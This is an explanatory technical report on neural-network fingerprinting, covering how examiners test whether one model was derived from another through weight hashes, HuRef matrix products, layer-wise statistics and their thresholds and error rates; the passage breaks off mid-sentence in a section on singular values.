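# Static and dynamic model fingerprinting: how to check whether one neural network was derived from another

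## What counts as derivation, and what the two kinds of fingerprint compare

Model fingerprinting is a group of techniques for checking whether one neural network was derived from another. The owner of one model, the source, claims that a second model, the suspect, was derived from it. The suspect belongs to somebody else, who presents it as separate work. To test the claim, an examiner takes the same measurements of both models, called fingerprints, and checks whether they match more closely than those of two separately trained networks would.

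The question arises because training a large network is expensive and copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes a scenario in which someone who holds a copy of an image generator may pass it on unchanged, release an altered version or run it as a commercial service. The problem remains when the weights are public. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that a user can fine-tune an open language model and then claim to have built it independently.

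A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of small units called neurons. In the standard account, which *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives, each neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer linearly and applies a non-linear function to the result. Most of the weights are the multipliers in these combinations, and large language models have billions of them. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the layers) together determine what the model computes.

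Before training, the developer fills the weights with random numbers, a step called random initialisation. Two developers will start from different numbers unless they share a file or a random seed. Training then repeatedly measures the error of the network's outputs on examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final weights depend on the starting ones, so they carry evidence of the network's origin. Two networks with different random starts and identical training data can end up equally accurate, yet their weights show no recognisable relation when compared position by position.

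Activations are the outputs of the neurons for a particular input. Unlike the weights, which are stored in the model's file, activations exist only while the model is processing an input.

### How one model can come from another

Shao and colleagues define a derived model as one that inherits "a substantial portion" of the source's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour, but they don't specify how large that portion must be. Common ways of deriving a model differ a good deal in how much of the source they keep.

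| Route | What the developer does | Source weights in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Duplicates the file | All, unchanged |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight at lower precision, for instance 8 bits in place of 32 | All, rounded |
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on a small, task-specific dataset | All, slightly shifted |
| Continued pretraining | Trains further on a large body of text | All, shifted further |
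| Pruning | Removes weights, neurons or layers, and usually retrains | The part that remains |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models | A share from each parent |
| Distillation | Trains a new model on the source's outputs | None |

Some of these routes change the original model a great deal. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied Llemma, which is derived from Meta's Llama 2 even though its developers trained it on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Parts of a network can also be derived. The same researchers traced each layer of the small Llama 3.2-3B to the layer of Llama 3.1-8B that supplied it, and found that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share some layers despite their different architectures.

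Published definitions disagree on whether a distilled model is derived from its teacher. Zhu and colleagues treat only the random initialisation as random, so they count a distilled model with its own random initialisation as independent. Chen and colleagues count such a model as stolen, because their "extracted copy" is a new network that an adversary with only query access trains on the original's answers. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines pirated models as modified copies and independent models as those trained "from scratch without any access" to the protected one, so a distilled model fits neither class. Shao and colleagues define derivation by inherited parameters, yet their benchmark lists distillation among the "parameter-altering" techniques that produce derivatives. Anyone comparing published detection rates therefore needs to know how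 each paper classified distilled models.

The term "derived" is clearer if it covers only models that start from the source's weights, with distillation named separately. A model can then be both derived and distilled, if its developer starts from the weights of one model and trains on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of "distillation activities at an industrial scale", according to iTnews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. Even if the accusation is true, comparing the companies' weights with those of the American models might not reveal any similarity.

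*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines an individually trained model as one that differs from the source in at least one of initial weights, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step), structure or training data. Read literally, this would count a network as independent even if it began from the source's initial weights and differed only in step size. A test of shared origin needs a stricter definition, in which an independent model starts from its own random weights and makes no use of the source's.

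### Static and dynamic fingerprints

This report follows Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024) in dividing fingerprints into two families, according to whether the examiner compares a property of the model or its behaviour. Their survey, *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, covers work from 2017 to 2024.

Static fingerprints come from a model's weights or from its training path. For the weights, the examiner may, for example, reduce each model's weights to a short code and compare the codes. For the training path, the suspect model's developer hands over intermediate weights saved during training and the order of the training data, and the examiner repeats parts of the training to see whether they produce the same weights. This involves running computations, but it still compares weights with weights. The survey's comparison table lists three static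 methods, all for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and fifteen dynamic ones. More static methods have since appeared, and Shao and colleagues describe several based on the attention matrices of language models.

Dynamic fingerprints come from running chosen test inputs through both models. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three sorts of input:

- Misclassified inputs are ones the source gets wrong. Competent classifiers agree on most easy cases whatever their origin, so a shared right answer is weak evidence and a shared mistake is much better. Researchers either collect natural mistakes or make new ones by altering an input slightly until the source errs.
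- Low-confidence inputs lie close to the source's decision boundary, where its two most probable labels nearly tie. A network whose boundary runs a little differently will often give the other label.
- Preset responses belong mainly to language models. The examiner has a list of prompts and the particular answer that the source gives to each, and looks for those answers in the suspect.

Static comparison generally requires white-box access (the examiner can read the model's weights and activations), since the weights have to be readable before anyone can compare them. Dynamic comparison sometimes requires it too, and sometimes needs only black-box access (the examiner can only send inputs and see outputs). DeepJudge, the testing framework of Chen and colleagues, offers six dynamic distances, all computed by running test inputs through both models. Two of them need only outputs: the difference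 in accuracy on deliberately perturbed inputs, and the distance between the models' output probabilities. The other four compare the outputs or activation states of individual neurons and whole layers, so they require white-box access to the suspect model.

Shao and colleagues split white-box methods into static, forward-pass and backward-pass ones. A forward pass yields activations, and a backward pass yields gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Both passes require an input, so both kinds of method count as dynamic. The line between static and dynamic is not always clear, because one of the hashing methods that Jiang and colleagues class as static computes part of its hash code from the outputs of convolution layers, which also require an input.

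### Fingerprints and watermarks

An examiner reads a fingerprint from a finished model, whereas the owner puts a watermark in. In a typical watermarking scheme that Sun and colleagues describe, the owner adds a term to the training objective that adjusts a chosen group of weights until applying a secret key to them yields a preset string of bits. To check a suspect model, the owner applies the key to the same group of weights and reads the resulting string.

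An owner must insert a watermark before releasing a model, which takes some computation and may reduce the model's quality. A fingerprint needs no preparation, so it also works for models already in circulation, but it doesn't carry a message chosen in advance by the owner, as a watermark does. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe watermark checking as verification with a key and fingerprinting as attribution by similarity. They regard conclusions from fingerprinting as generally probabilistic.

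Papers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. "Instructional fingerprinting", a method for language models, trains the model to produce a set text whenever a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues list it among fingerprints even though they define fingerprints as non-invasive, while Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both class such methods as watermarks. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that "model fingerprinting" once meant only non-invasive techniques, but they now use it for everything that identifies a model and divide it into "intrinsic" and "invasive" branches. *ForgetMark* (2026) follows that usage, and its "fingerprint" is a set of answers that the owner trains the model to suppress. Whatever its name, a method works as a watermark if it requires a change to the source model before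 release.

### Thresholds, errors and p-values

Every fingerprint comparison produces a degree of similarity, so someone has to set a threshold for how much similarity is enough to conclude that one model was derived from another. In *IrisFP* (2026), a method for image classifiers, the threshold is the minimum matching rate for declaring a model pirated.

An examiner has 100 test inputs and the source model's response to each. A model's matching rate is the share of those responses that it repeats. The examiner measures this rate for 20 reference models known to be derived and 50 known to be independent, to learn what rates to expect. The examiner then sets the threshold at 60 per cent.

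- Nineteen of the derived models reach 60 and one scores 52. That one is a false negative, a derived model that the test misses, and the false negative rate is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent.
- Forty-nine of the independent models stay below 60 and one scores 63. That one is a false positive, an independent model that the test declares derived, and the false positive rate is 1 in 50, or 2 per cent.

A threshold of 65 would remove the false positive but also miss any derived model that scores between 60 and 65. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report how many derived models a method catches at a stated limit on false positives, since it is easy to improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

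Now the suspect scores 72. The p-value is the chance of a match at least this strong if the suspect were independent. None of the 50 independent reference models got to 72. Counting the suspect itself as one more possible independent model, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (50 + 1), about 0.02. A suspect with 61 would receive the same verdict from the threshold on weaker evidence: one independent model did at least as well, so the p-value is 2/51, about 0.04. Fifty reference models cannot support a figure below 1/51 however perfect the match, and the estimate is worth little if the suspect's training differs greatly from theirs. (Some weight comparisons give exact p-values without any reference models.)

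The chance that one model was derived from another depends on both the test result and how plausible derivation was before the test, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 98 per cent chance of derivation. The test above would wrongly flag about 20 models if it were run on 1,000 independent models from a public website.

### Related, earlier, unlawful

A fingerprint match, even one beyond doubt, is direct evidence only that the two models are related. This is one of three claims that may be at issue.

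Showing that two models are related does not establish which came first. Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which is the same hypothesis if the models are swapped. If it is rejected, the suspect may have come from the source, the source from the suspect, or both from a common ancestor. For example, two companies that each fine-tune Llama 2 have related models, though neither has taken anything from the other. Shao and colleagues observe that tests using preset responses are asymmetric, since testing B with A's prompts can give a different result from testing A with B's. This asymmetry does not establish the order either, because it comes from the choice of prompts, and the owner of the later model can also choose prompts. Release dates and training logs are usually better evidence of order.

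Whether the use was unlawful depends on permission, which can't be determined from a model's weights or answers. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover earlier Gemma models but not Gemma 4, allow anyone to distribute derivatives if they pass on the use restrictions, provide a copy of the agreement, mark modified files and include a notice. A fine-tune can therefore match Gemma perfectly even when its developer has followed the terms. Xu and colleagues recount the 2024 case of Llama3-V, in which the complaint was about missing attribution to an openly released model.

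The absence of a match doesn't settle the legal question either. Google counts as a "Model Derivative" any model that acquires Gemma's patterns through distillation, including training on synthetic text that Gemma produced, so a developer may be bound by the terms even if their model contains none of Gemma's weights. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) asks whether the general law would treat distillation as theft or merely as learning, given that AI outputs may not be copyrightable. Shao and colleagues' remark that high similarity "often indicates copyright infringement" moves from similarity to infringement without considering which model came first or what the licence allows.

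### What each level of access allows

Even for the first claim, what an examiner can establish depends on access to the model. The examiner may have the model file because someone posted it publicly or because the examiner obtained it lawfully for forensic study, the two cases that *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* mentions. Otherwise, the examiner can only query the online service. Services differ in what they return. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes output probabilities in black-box access, while a user of an image generator typically sees only pictures. Liu and colleagues add a grey-box level for services that expose limited internal information.

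| Access to the suspect | Evidence open to the examiner | Kind of fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Training record | Saved intermediate weights and data order | Static |
| White-box, reading the file | Weights and architecture | Static |
| White-box, running the model | Activations, gradients and outputs for chosen inputs | Dynamic |
| Grey-box | Outputs, plus whichever internals the service exposes | Mostly dynamic |
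| Black-box with probabilities | Responses and their probabilities | Dynamic |
| Black-box, responses only | Labels, text or images | Dynamic |

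## Screening for copies with a hash of the weights

An owner who fears copying doesn't always have a particular suspect. The copy could be any of thousands of files in a public library, and fully comparing each one with the source would be slow. In *Perceptual Hashing of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Model Copy Detection*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed searching the library with hashes, borrowing the idea from image retrieval. (This is not the Chen group that built DeepJudge.) A hash function turns an input of any size into a short code of fixed length. The examiner hashes every model in the library once, stores the codes, and then compares codes instead of models.

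### Exact copies and altered copies

The best-known hashes are cryptographic. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If two model files share a SHA-256 code, the examiner can treat them as bit-for-bit identical without setting a threshold. Sites that host models already use such codes to detect duplicate uploads, according to He, Chen and colleagues in *LoRA-Hash* (2026).

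The method fails if the copier changes the file at all. Flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the code, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Changing the last decimal place of a single weight, or saving the file in another format, produces a code no closer to the original than an unrelated model's code would be. So a mismatch is no evidence that the suspect model is independent.

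A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar inputs. The usual measure of difference is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ, here divided by the code length. If the bits behave like coin tosses, two unrelated models will differ at about half the positions. A lightly altered copy should differ at only a few, so the examiner sets a threshold between these two levels.

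The inputs to a hash determine which models count as similar. *Perceptual Hash of Neural Networks* (2022) describes codes computed from the type of each layer, its number of weights and the amount of arithmetic it performs, but not from the values of the weights. Two developers who separately train the same standard architecture would therefore get the same code, so a match is useful for finding models of similar design but is poor evidence of copying.

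### From weights to bits

Chen and colleagues' hash uses the weights themselves. It is for convolutional networks, and it has four steps:

1. Keep only the important weights, meaning those with the largest absolute values. Research on model compression has found that a network can lose most of its small weights with little harm.
2. Cut the remaining weights into segments.
3. Compute a normality statistic for each segment, a single number for how far the weights in it depart from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve.
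4. Turn these numbers into bits and join them into one code.

A statistic that summarises many large weights should change little when a copier fine-tunes the model or prunes small weights that the first step has already discarded. Chen and colleagues tested the hash on a library of 3,565 models. In *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, Yang and Chen (2025) later reran the method with its original settings. These kept one weight in sixteen and flagged any two models whose codes differed at fewer than 32 per cent of positions.

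We can work through the procedure by hand with twelve weights. We keep the eight largest in absolute value, in their original order, and split them into four pairs. A normality statistic needs far more than two numbers, so we use the mean of each pair instead. We then assign each mean two bits: 00 below −0.3, 01 from −0.3 to 0, 10 from 0 to 0.3, and 11 above 0.3.

| Model | Weights | Means of the pairs | Code | Distance from source |
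|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.44, −0.03, 0.18, −0.55, 0.02, −0.31, 0.61, 0.05, −0.22, −0.47, −0.01, 0.29 | 0.31, −0.43, 0.195, −0.09 | 11 00 10 01 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.41, −0.02, 0.17, −0.56, 0.00, −0.30, 0.62, 0.04, −0.21, −0.46, −0.02, 0.28 | 0.29, −0.43, 0.205, −0.09 | 10 00 10 01 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Independent model | −0.38, 0.04, −0.26, 0.19, −0.03, 0.35, 0.52, 0.01, 0.24, −0.17, 0.06, −0.33 | −0.32, 0.27, 0.38, −0.25 | 00 10 11 01 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

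Fine-tuning moved all twelve weights, but only the first mean crossed a boundary, so one bit changed. With a threshold of 0.32, the examiner flags the copy but not the independent model. The SHA-256 codes of the source and the copy would differ in about 128 of their 256 bits.

### Weights that aren't Gaussian

Measuring departures from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) makes most sense if the weights roughly follow one. Yang and Chen object that whether they do depends on how the developer trained the network. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme, together tend to produce a roughly Gaussian distribution. A network that starts from uniformly distributed random numbers and trains without the penalty can end up with a quite different distribution.

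Yang and Chen trained eight convolutional networks in this second way. When they fine-tuned six of them on photographs of house numbers, the normality hash put every copy more than 0.32 away from its source, so it missed them all. They chose these conditions to expose the weakness, and they don't report the same comparison for networks with ordinary regularisation. Their result shows that the normality hash can fail badly, but not how often it would on a real site.

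Their own hash replaces the normality statistic with two others. For a segment of n weights x₁, …, xₙ with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the skewness S and kurtosis K are

S = (1/n) Σ [(xᵢ − μ)/σ]³

K = (1/n) Σ [(xᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Kurtosis is large when a few weights lie far from the rest, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The segment −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.6 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35, which gives S ≈ 1.15 and K ≈ 2.33. Doubling all four weights changes neither S nor K. Both formulas work for any distribution.

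Yang and Chen found these statistics robust but not very good at telling architectures apart, so they added 21 numbers about the layout: a scaled count of the convolutional layers, and the share of the weights in each of the first 20. They compress all the features with a logarithm, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and round each to one of a fixed number of levels, which they write in binary. The full code has 484 bits. The distance between two models is

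D = 0.8 × D(statistics) + 0.2 × D(layout)

where each term on the right is a Hamming distance. On the same eight networks, fine-tuned copies stayed below 0.32, as did pruned copies that had lost less than 70 per cent of their weights.

A final step encrypts the code by flipping bits according to a secret key. This is meant to stop a copier from working out the code and adjusting the copy until it no longer matches, but it gives little protection. The key flips the same positions in the source's code and the copy's code, so the distance between them stays the same. A copier who knows the method and has the source's weights can compute both codes without the key and keep altering the copy until they are far enough apart.

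The hash also matched distilled models, which Yang and Chen count as a success. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, and the distances stayed well below the threshold throughout. But Yang and Chen don't mention starting the students from the teachers' weights. If a randomly initialized student matches its teacher, the hash probably reflects something that separately trained networks of the same architecture share, such as the typical shape of each layer's weight distribution.

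Yang and Chen's test of eight independent networks doesn't show how well the hash separates networks with the same architecture, because no two of the eight shared one. The 28 distances between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, all above the threshold, but differences in layout contributed to these distances. When two networks have identical layouts, the layout term is zero, and the hash flags them if fewer than 40 per cent of the statistical bits differ. Yang and Chen don't report how often this happens when developers independently train the same standard network from scratch.

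### Learned hashes

Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Model Protection with Piracy Identification and Tampering Localization Capability*, trained a neural network to produce the code instead of choosing statistics by hand. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the hashing network has two branches and takes the suspect's pruned convolutional and fully connected layers as input. It must be trained on both derived and independent models. Training makes the codes of a source and its altered copies more similar, and those of independent models less similar.

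This learned hash produced many false positives. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection*, blamed its lack of information about layout, which allowed networks with completely different structures to receive nearly the same code. (They are a different group from the Liu team behind *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*.) Liu, Chen and colleagues added a third branch, in which a graph neural network turns a graph of the suspect's layout into a 128-bit structure code. The weight branches supply another 50 bits, and a final set of layers merges the two into a code of length 100. Because few graphs of neural networks were available for training, they trained the structure branch first on 188 graphs of molecules and then on 98 graphs of vision models.

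The paper defines the codes as strings of bits and measures the distance between two codes by their mean squared difference, which can't exceed 1 for bits. But it reports distances as high as 374.7, so the actual codes must contain larger numbers. A threshold of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that one bit in ten differs.

For the main test, they used 325 vision models from TIMM, a public library, plus 11 models from the families used in training. They paired models at random to count false alarms, and made altered copies to count how many the hash detected. The baseline was Xiong and colleagues' hash.

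| Models compared with the source | Flagged at 0.1: Liu and colleagues | Flagged at 0.1: baseline | Flagged at 0.5: Liu and colleagues | Flagged at 0.5: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models (false alarms) | 2.69% | 9.50% | 10.45% | 17.46% |
| Fine-tuned copies | 100% | 96.88% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies without their smallest weights | 100% | 96.35% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies without randomly chosen weights | 100% | 95.50% | 100% | 100% |
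| Copies with strong noise in half of their weights | 60.06% | Not reported | 92.94% | Not reported |

The improvement over the baseline is clear, but the copies had undergone only a few kinds of change. The fine-tuned copies were trained for ten passes over small image datasets. The pruned ones had lost between 10 and 90 per cent of their weights, and the noisy ones had Gaussian noise added to 1, 20 or 50 per cent of their weights. Liu and colleagues had trained the hashing network on these same three kinds of change, and they tested no merged or distilled models. With the strongest noise, the examiner can catch 60 per cent of copies at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 2.69 per cent, or 93 per cent of copies at a threshold with a rate of 10.45 per cent.

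The false-alarm figure may also be too low. The 98 graphs used to train the structure branch came from the same 325 models, so the branch had already seen some of the layouts in the test. Random pairs from a varied library also mostly differ in layout, the information the new branch adds. Separately trained networks with identical layouts are harder to tell apart here too, and Liu and colleagues don't report a separate rate for them.

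### Hashing small adapters

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. Their product ΔW = B × A is the change to W, so the adapter file needs to hold only A and B. Users of the site Civitai share many such adapters for image generators, each adding a particular character or style.

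He and colleagues studied 500 of these adapters and found that most entries of ΔW are close to zero while a few are very large. Removing many of the small entries barely affected the pictures, but removing a tiny fraction of the largest ones ruined them. Their LoRA-Hash therefore uses only the extreme values. It multiplies B by A to recover ΔW for each layer, standardises the entries, joins the layers into one sequence and cuts it into N + 1 segments. Each bit is 1 if a segment's maximum exceeds the next segment's maximum, and 0 otherwise. Comparing the minimums in the same way gives another N bits.

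Multiplying the adapter's two matrices before hashing matters because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling A and halving B changes both matrices but not the adapter's effect. When He and colleagues hashed the stored matrices directly, the hash did little better than guessing.

They also derive a false positive rate from theory. If each of the L bits of an unrelated adapter's code matches with probability one half, independently of the others, the chance of a distance at or below a threshold τ is approximately

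Φ((τ − 0.5) / √(1/(4L)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For τ = 0.04 and at least 128 bits they put this below one in a million. But the bits aren't independent, since neighbouring ones share a segment, and real adapters for the same base model have patterns in common. He and colleagues acknowledge that the actual rate is higher because of these shared patterns.

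With the threshold set on a pool of unrelated adapters to hold false positives to 0.1 per cent, LoRA-Hash detected 99.43 per cent of disguised copies, the normality hash 87.50 per cent, Liu and colleagues' hash 70.45 per cent and Yang and Chen's 23.30 per cent. It is surprising that the normality hash did better than Yang and Chen's, because adapter weights are far from Gaussian and Yang and Chen designed their hash for such weights. Avoiding the Gaussian assumption evidently isn't enough to make a hash robust.

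The disguises were noise, pruning, low-rank approximation and rewriting the matrices without changing their product. He and colleagues assume that the copier doesn't retrain the adapter, and they count an adapter as a copy only if its pictures still look much like the original's. If someone trains an adapter further until its pictures change, the result is still derived from the original, but LoRA-Hash isn't meant to flag it. In a harder test, which He and colleagues call a worst case, LoRA-Hash caught only 51 per cent of copies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

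### Searching a million models

Hashing is fast enough for very large libraries. Yang and Chen's method takes about a second per model on an ordinary processor, so one machine could hash a million models in about twelve days, and the codes would take up about 60 megabytes. However, the search can cover only models whose files the examiner can read.

False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. If an owner searches a library of one million unrelated models with a hash that flags 2.69 per cent of them, the search returns about 26,900 false alarms. If the library also contains 20 copies and the hash finds them all, only about one in 1,350 flagged models is a copy. The baseline's rate of 9.50 per cent would produce 95,000 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 1,000.

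A match from such a search is far too weak to support an accusation, but it helps the examiner choose which models to check more closely. If a closer check takes one minute per model, checking the flagged models would take about 19 days, compared with almost two years for the whole library. The examiner can start with the models at the smallest distances and compare their weights directly with the source's. For large language models, this direct comparison requires its own methods.

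## Comparing the weights of large language models

The simplest way to compare two language models directly is to treat each one as a very long list of numbers. The examiner writes out the source's weights in a fixed order as a vector v, writes out the suspect's in the same order as a vector w, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| × |w|)

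Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Fine-tuning barely changes the cosine because a pretrained model needs only small adjustments to learn a new task. If the adjustments form a vector that is perpendicular to v and 5 per cent as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or 0.9988. For two separately trained models, the products in the sum are negative about as often as positive, so they nearly cancel. The cosine of two random vectors with seven billion entries is typically around 0.00001.

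In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with fourteen other models of the same size. The ten models derived from it, including Chinese-LLaMA, whose developers had continued pretraining in a new language, had similarity scores between 0.9952 and 0.9991. The four independent models scored between 0.003 and 0.015, with LLaMA-2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, scoring highest. These four scores are tiny but well above chance, so separately trained models have a little in common.

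The same researchers tried to remove the similarity by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an extra term in the training objective that penalised a high cosine. As the cosine fell, the model's benchmark results soon dropped to the level of guessing. Further training is therefore a poor way to hide a copy, but a copier can use an easier method that requires no training.

### Same outputs, different weights

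Suppose a small network has two inputs, three hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its two incoming weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. It then multiplies this value by its outgoing weight and passes it to the output. Someone copies the network and moves each hidden unit, with all its weights, to a different position.

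| Position | Source: incoming weights | Source: outgoing weight | Copy: incoming weights | Copy: outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1 | 1 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | −2 | 2, −1 | 1 |

For the inputs 3 and 1, the source's hidden units have the values 5, 0 and 4, and the output is 5 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −3. The copy's units have the values 0, 4 and 5, and the output is also −3. The two networks give the same output for every input, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. But eight of the nine weights have changed, and the cosine between the two lists of weights is −0.28.

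A change to the weights that leaves the outputs the same is a reparameterisation, and large language models allow several kinds. Nearly all these models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, its embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works much like the small network above. Attention uses four weight matrices, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). How strongly a token with vector x attends to one with vector y depends on the number xQKᵀyᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Q and K therefore affect the result only through the product QKᵀ, and V and O only through VO.

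Zeng and colleagues list three reparameterisations:

- The copier reorders the hidden units of a feed-forward part, as in the example.
- The copier picks an invertible matrix C and replaces Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, which leaves QKᵀ unchanged. A similar change works for V and O.
- The copier reorders the entries of every embedding, and adjusts all the matrices that read or write those entries.

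They describe the list as complete, but it needs adjusting for current models. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, examines two common components. Rotary position embedding marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, which rules out most choices of C. RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size, lets the copier also flip the signs of embedding entries or multiply all the embeddings by a constant.

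These disguises work against plain cosine similarity. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7b with two disguised copies and found a similarity of 0.39 for the reordered copy and 0.60 for the rescaled one. Neither fell to zero, probably because each disguise left some of the matrices unchanged.

### Products that cancel the disguise

HuRef compares products of matrices in which the copier's changes cancel. It computes three for each layer it uses:

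M₁ = XQKᵀXᵀ

M₂ = XVOXᵀ

M₃ = XF₁F₂Xᵀ

F₁ and F₂ are the two feed-forward matrices, and each row of X is the embedding of one chosen token. Suppose the copier reorders the embedding entries with a permutation matrix P and also applies C to the attention matrices. Then X becomes XP, Q becomes PᵀQC, and Kᵀ becomes C⁻¹KᵀP. The first product is now

(XP)(PᵀQC)(C⁻¹KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = XQKᵀXᵀ

because PPᵀ and CC⁻¹ both equal the identity matrix. The other two products stay the same for similar reasons. Sign flips cancel too, and rescaling the embeddings can at most multiply a whole product by a constant, which doesn't affect a cosine.

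To choose the tokens for X, the examiner runs a large standard text collection through the model's tokeniser, discards tokens that never occur and keeps a fixed number of the rarest ones. Discarding unused tokens removes vocabulary that a later developer added, and rare tokens are kept because their embeddings change little in further training. Because the number of tokens is fixed, the products have the same size for every model. HuRef uses only the products from the last two layers, which gives six matrices, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of matrices.

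On the same fourteen models, HuRef scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.9995 for the derived models and from 0.0003 to 0.032 for the independent ones. The two lowest scores among the derived models belonged to Chinese-Alpaca and Chinese-LLaMA, which both scored above 0.995 on plain cosine similarity. HuRef is somewhat more sensitive to training than plain cosine similarity because it multiplies four matrices together, which compounds the changes in each.

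HuRef doesn't tolerate every reparameterisation. Just before attention, a transformer normalises each vector and multiplies every entry by a learned number, its gain. A copier can double one gain and halve the corresponding row of Q, K and V. The outputs stay the same, but M₁ and M₂ change because X does not change to compensate. The examiner can prevent this by multiplying the gains into the matrices of both models before comparing them, which also helps with every method below.

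HuRef also has a version for owners who don't want to publish their weights. The owner uses an image generator to convert the products into a picture of a dog, then publishes the picture with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that the picture comes from the weights without revealing them. Models with the same base should produce similar dogs. In a test with 72 people, Zeng and colleagues measured 94.74 per cent accuracy, though they acknowledge that the generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models.

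### Standard deviations, layer by layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use far less information. For each layer l, they compute σₗ, the standard deviation of all the entries of Q. The values from the first layer to the last form a curve:

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

They do the same for K, V and O. The score for each kind of matrix is the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves:

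ρ = corr(S_source, S_suspect)

If the models have different numbers of layers, linear interpolation stretches the shorter curve to the length of the longer one. The method also works on a mixture of experts made from an ordinary model by replacing each feed-forward part with several alternatives, as long as the conversion keeps the attention matrices.

Reordering the entries of a matrix in any way doesn't change their standard deviation, so it leaves the curves unchanged. Rotations leave them nearly unchanged, because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared entries and the average entry is close to zero. Yoon and colleagues also normalise each curve to mean zero and unit variance. This makes the method robust to rescaling, as they claim, but only if the copier rescales every layer by the same factor.

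Suppose a four-layer model has a Q curve, in thousandths, of 20, 22, 26, 24. A fine-tuned copy with the curve 20.2, 22.1, 25.8, 24.1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the source. If the copier instead doubles Q and halves K in the first layer of the source, QKᵀ and the outputs stay the same, but the curve becomes 40, 22, 26, 24 and the correlation drops to −0.63.

Scores are also hard to interpret because independent models can have correlated curves. Their plain cosine similarity is near zero, but when Yoon and colleagues compared the layer-by-layer standard deviations of twelve models, most correlations lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Within Alibaba's Qwen family they ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar standard deviations, so a curve of 40 or 50 points contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence. A correlation of 0.8 may be high for two unrelated models but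 unremarkable for two that one company trained separately with the same recipe. The method's best-known result, a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, led to a public dispute in which Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's.

### Singular values and directions

Any matrix W can be written as

W = L × S × Rᵀ

where the columns of L and R are perpendicular directions of length one, and S has the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In effect, W takes each direction in one set, stretches it by a singular value and turns it into a direction in the other set. Rotating W, or reordering its rows or columns, changes the directions but not the singular values. The large singular values are also fairly stable under fine-tuning, which mainly affects directions with small ones, according to earlier research that Wang and colleagues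 cite.

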